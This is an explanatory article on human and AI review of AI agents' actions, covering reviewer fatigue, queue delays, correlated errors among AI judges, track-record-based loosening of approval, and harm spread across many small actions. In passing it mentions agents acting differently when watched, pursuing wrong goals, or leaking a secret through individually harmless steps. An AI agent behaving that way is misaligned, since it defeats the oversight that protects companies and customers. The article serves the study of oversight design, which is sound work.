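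This result comes from a mathematical model with assumed numbers, not from observing real reviewers. But it suggests that reviewers who skim when busy may be responding sensibly to a bad situation, in which case telling them to be more careful won't help much.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, if the load exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. In the example with 9.5 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer who works at the same speed would cut the average delay from two hours to about eight minutes. Both reviewers would then be idle slightly more than half the time, which might look wasteful to a manager but keeps the queue short.

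### Why reviewing everything can be less safe

Sending every action to a person might also make that person worse at reviewing. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explored this with a simulation of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should never run. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and an AI model scored the ambiguous ones. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer.

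The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews reaches a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20 percent. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the chance is 50 percent at the 50th review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if every action is sent |
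|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. But no real person reviewed the actions, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, acknowledging that the result follows directly from that assumption. The curve also doesn't account for rest, so a reviewer who sees 125 actions over a week gets as tired as one who sees them in an afternoon.

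There is some similar evidence from real people. Anthropic's paid testers also got worse during a session, though they started far short of the perfect record that Turan's simulated reviewer began with.

The result also depends on the risk scores. If the software chose at random which actions skip review, the reviewer would catch more by seeing all of them, because even a tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five and nobody catches those that skip review. Leaving actions out helps only when they are mostly safe, so that the dangerous ones reach the reviewer sooner. Turan's software wasn't very good at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. To avoid missing any dangerous actions, it had to flag nearly all the safe ones too.

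Deciding what counts as safe was also difficult. Turan had an AI model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. A company would have to settle that disagreement before deciding which actions to leave out.

### Which parts of the wait an AI assistant can shorten

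Queue time is the easiest part of the delay for an AI assistant to shorten, by settling low-risk cases or preparing files for the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer who gets 9.5 cases an hour spends six minutes on each, including one minute looking for documents. If an assistant finds the documents in advance, the reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, and the average delay falls from two hours to 24 minutes. The reviewer still spends five minutes judging each case, so the protection should be about the same.

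That assumes the assistant finds everything that matters. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example of an AI judge that flagged a faulty answer only after seeing the three source passages behind it. A human reviewer with an incomplete file can miss a fault for the same reason, and a neat summary may make the gap harder to notice. The reviewer therefore needs the original documents and a list of where the assistant looked. The company could also have someone search for the documents independently in a sample of cases, to measure how often the assistant leaves out something important.

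Reducing the average time per case can also lengthen the wait. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, people need about an hour to handle a case themselves, but only half an hour to check an AI's draft. In 15 percent of cases, an error gets past the check, and correcting it later takes more than two hours on average. The average time per case still falls, from 60 minutes to 51. But if one case arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 42 minutes before anyone starts on a case, compared with 33 minutes without AI, because the occasional long correction delays every case behind it. The time saved on ordinary cases outweighs these delays only when the team is close to its limit, with more than about three cases arriving every four hours.

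Examination is harder to shorten safely. An AI can read a long file in seconds, but a company needs to know how many faults it catches before letting it replace a human check, as factories and breast-screening clinics did. The reviewing AI also needs to be independent of the system it reviews. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI code reviewer from the same model family as the AI that wrote the code doesn't provide an independent check. If they share blind spots, the two together miss nearly as much as one alone. This argument comes from statistical theory, but it leads to the practical suggestion of giving the reviewer a written specification. Without one, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself and may approve a program that works well but does the wrong thing.

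An AI assistant can do very little to shorten evidence time. If a company releases new payment software to 1 percent of its customers for a day to see whether it fails, an assistant can read each error report as it arrives, but it still has to wait for customers to make payments. Simulated tests are an exception, because a company can run thousands of them at once, but they are useful only to the extent that the simulation resembles what customers will do.

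An AI assistant shouldn't shorten a required wait that exists for someone else's benefit. If a bank gives a customer 24 hours to object to a large transfer, the customer may need that time to read the message about it, even if the AI finishes its own checks in a second.

### Different AI reviewers, same mistakes

A company could try to make the examination more independent by using reviewing models from several developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much this helps. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers to the same question, in 400 cases with an existing reference judgement. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time.

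If two models are each wrong 8 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 6 cases out of 1,000. But the errors of these three models had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. For two models with that correlation:

chance that both are wrong = 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

Both models will be wrong in about 48 cases out of 1,000. When the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong about 60 percent of the time, so it is a weak safeguard in the cases that matter most. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the three models together provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

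Choosing models from different companies made almost no difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google's Gemini family. The leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller, less capable models, but the smaller ones made many more errors of their own. A majority vote among 11 models of both kinds was right in 91.5 percent of cases, compared with 93.3 percent for a vote among the three leading models.

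Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference judgements, because three accurate models will all disagree with a wrong judgement and appear to fail together. Choosing the better of two answers is also a different task from approving an agent's actions. The result is still a good reason not to assume that two AI approvals are twice as reassuring as one.

The problem seems to extend beyond chatbots reviewing each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between large language models and a different kind of AI judge. The data weren't enough to tell whether the correlation came from similar training, from reading the instructions too literally or from disagreement among the human raters.

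Shared errors also make it harder to measure how good a reviewing model is. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. They therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer or model family. A company that used one AI to measure how many faults another catches could easily overestimate the number.

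A more reliable test would be to plant known faults and count how many the reviewer catches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this for human reviewers, and also suggests keeping some decisions for people so that they don't lose their skills. The planted faults should include mistakes that the agent made without noticing, because a reviewing model could catch 90 percent of the faults that people invent but almost none of the mistakes that both it and the agent tend to make.

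### Relaxing approval for reliable agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out AI safety research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In a companion report on AI agents, human intervention depends on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and approval requirements would loosen as agents prove reliable.

This largely agrees with the model, in which a riskier action has a higher p or L and so should get a longer review. Being able to reverse an action reduces L. If a company could undo a change quickly enough to limit a $1,000,000 loss to $10,000, the recommended review would fall from 37 minutes to none. Building a good way to undo changes might therefore save more time than hiring faster reviewers. Someone would still have to notice the problem quickly, as with any form of provisional release.

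A more reliable agent has a lower p, but a company needs a lot of evidence to show that p is low. Under the model, a million-dollar action should skip review only if p is below 1 in 40,000. By the 3/n rule applied earlier to Utah's prescription pilot, showing this would take 120,000 comparable actions without a harmful one.

| Possible loss | Harmless actions so far | Highest plausible p | Recommended examination |
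|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 37 minutes |
| $1,000,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 14 minutes |
| $1,000,000 | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | None |
| $50,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | None |

A busy coding agent might complete 6,000 small changes within months, so gradually relaxing approval requirements is realistic for modest risks. Few companies will ever have 120,000 comparable actions that could each lose the company $1,000,000. A good record on small changes can't substitute for that missing record, because large changes may be harder or give the agent more ways to cause harm. A new version of the agent also makes the old record less relevant.

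The company has to count harmful actions that a reviewer stopped, since they show what the agent would have done without review. It also has to allow for harm that nobody has discovered yet. Even then, a record can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it detects that someone is watching. The companion report acknowledges that its controls don't address an agent that works as its developers built it but pursues the wrong goals.

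### When nobody knows the risk

For a new system, p and L are mostly guesses. Moderate errors have a fairly small effect, because doubling either one adds only seven minutes to the wait. A bad guess is more serious if it leads the company to skip the review.

Suppose an action could lose $1,000,000, and the company thinks the chance of that loss, p, is 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. The company skips the review, so its expected cost is $1,000 per action instead of $294 with the best review. If it makes the opposite mistake, it spends 37 minutes reviewing an action that didn't need review, and its expected cost is $76 instead of $10. The first mistake wastes about $706 and the second about $66, so a company that can't tell which mistake it is making should usually review.

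The company's own L may also be too low, since other people can bear much of the loss. If a harmful action would cost $1,000,000 in total but the company would pay only $20,000 of it, then under the model the company does best to skip the review. Everyone else would be better off if it spent 37 minutes on one. This is one reason to let a law or an outside body decide which actions have to wait. When the possible harm is a death or an irreversible disaster, an average in dollars may be the wrong basis for the decision.

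Another approach, which doesn't require estimating p, is to make an agent pause when something specific is missing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, describe an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus". If the company employs several Sarahs, and the instruction gives no amount or reason, the agent should ask for the missing details. It should also pause if it can't confirm that an earlier step worked, or if it is about to make a commitment that nobody explicitly authorised. If one limited check could settle the question, the agent would run it; otherwise, it would hand the decision to a person.

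In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions. It remained usable in 75 to 92 percent of the scenarios where the agent had authorisation. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also argue that the usual tests of agents reward finishing tasks, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that checks. A company that chooses agents by those scores may end up with ones that are less likely to pause when they should.

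### Many small actions

The model evaluates one action at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up across several. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps might reasonably approve it.

Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 customer records to another company, one at a time, and each record would cost $100 if the recipient shouldn't have it. With p at 0.001, pLD for one record is 8 cents, far below the $20 needed to justify a review. But a single misunderstanding about the recipient would make all 10,000 transfers harmful. The total loss could be $1,000,000, and the model's recommended wait for a loss of that size is 37 minutes.

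The reviewer should therefore examine the plan before the agent sends the first record. If the agent has no fixed plan, the company could keep a running total of the possible loss and stop the agent for review when the total reaches $25,000, which in this case would be after 250 records. The total has to include every agent working on the same job. Otherwise, 50 agents could send 200 records each without any of them reaching the limit.
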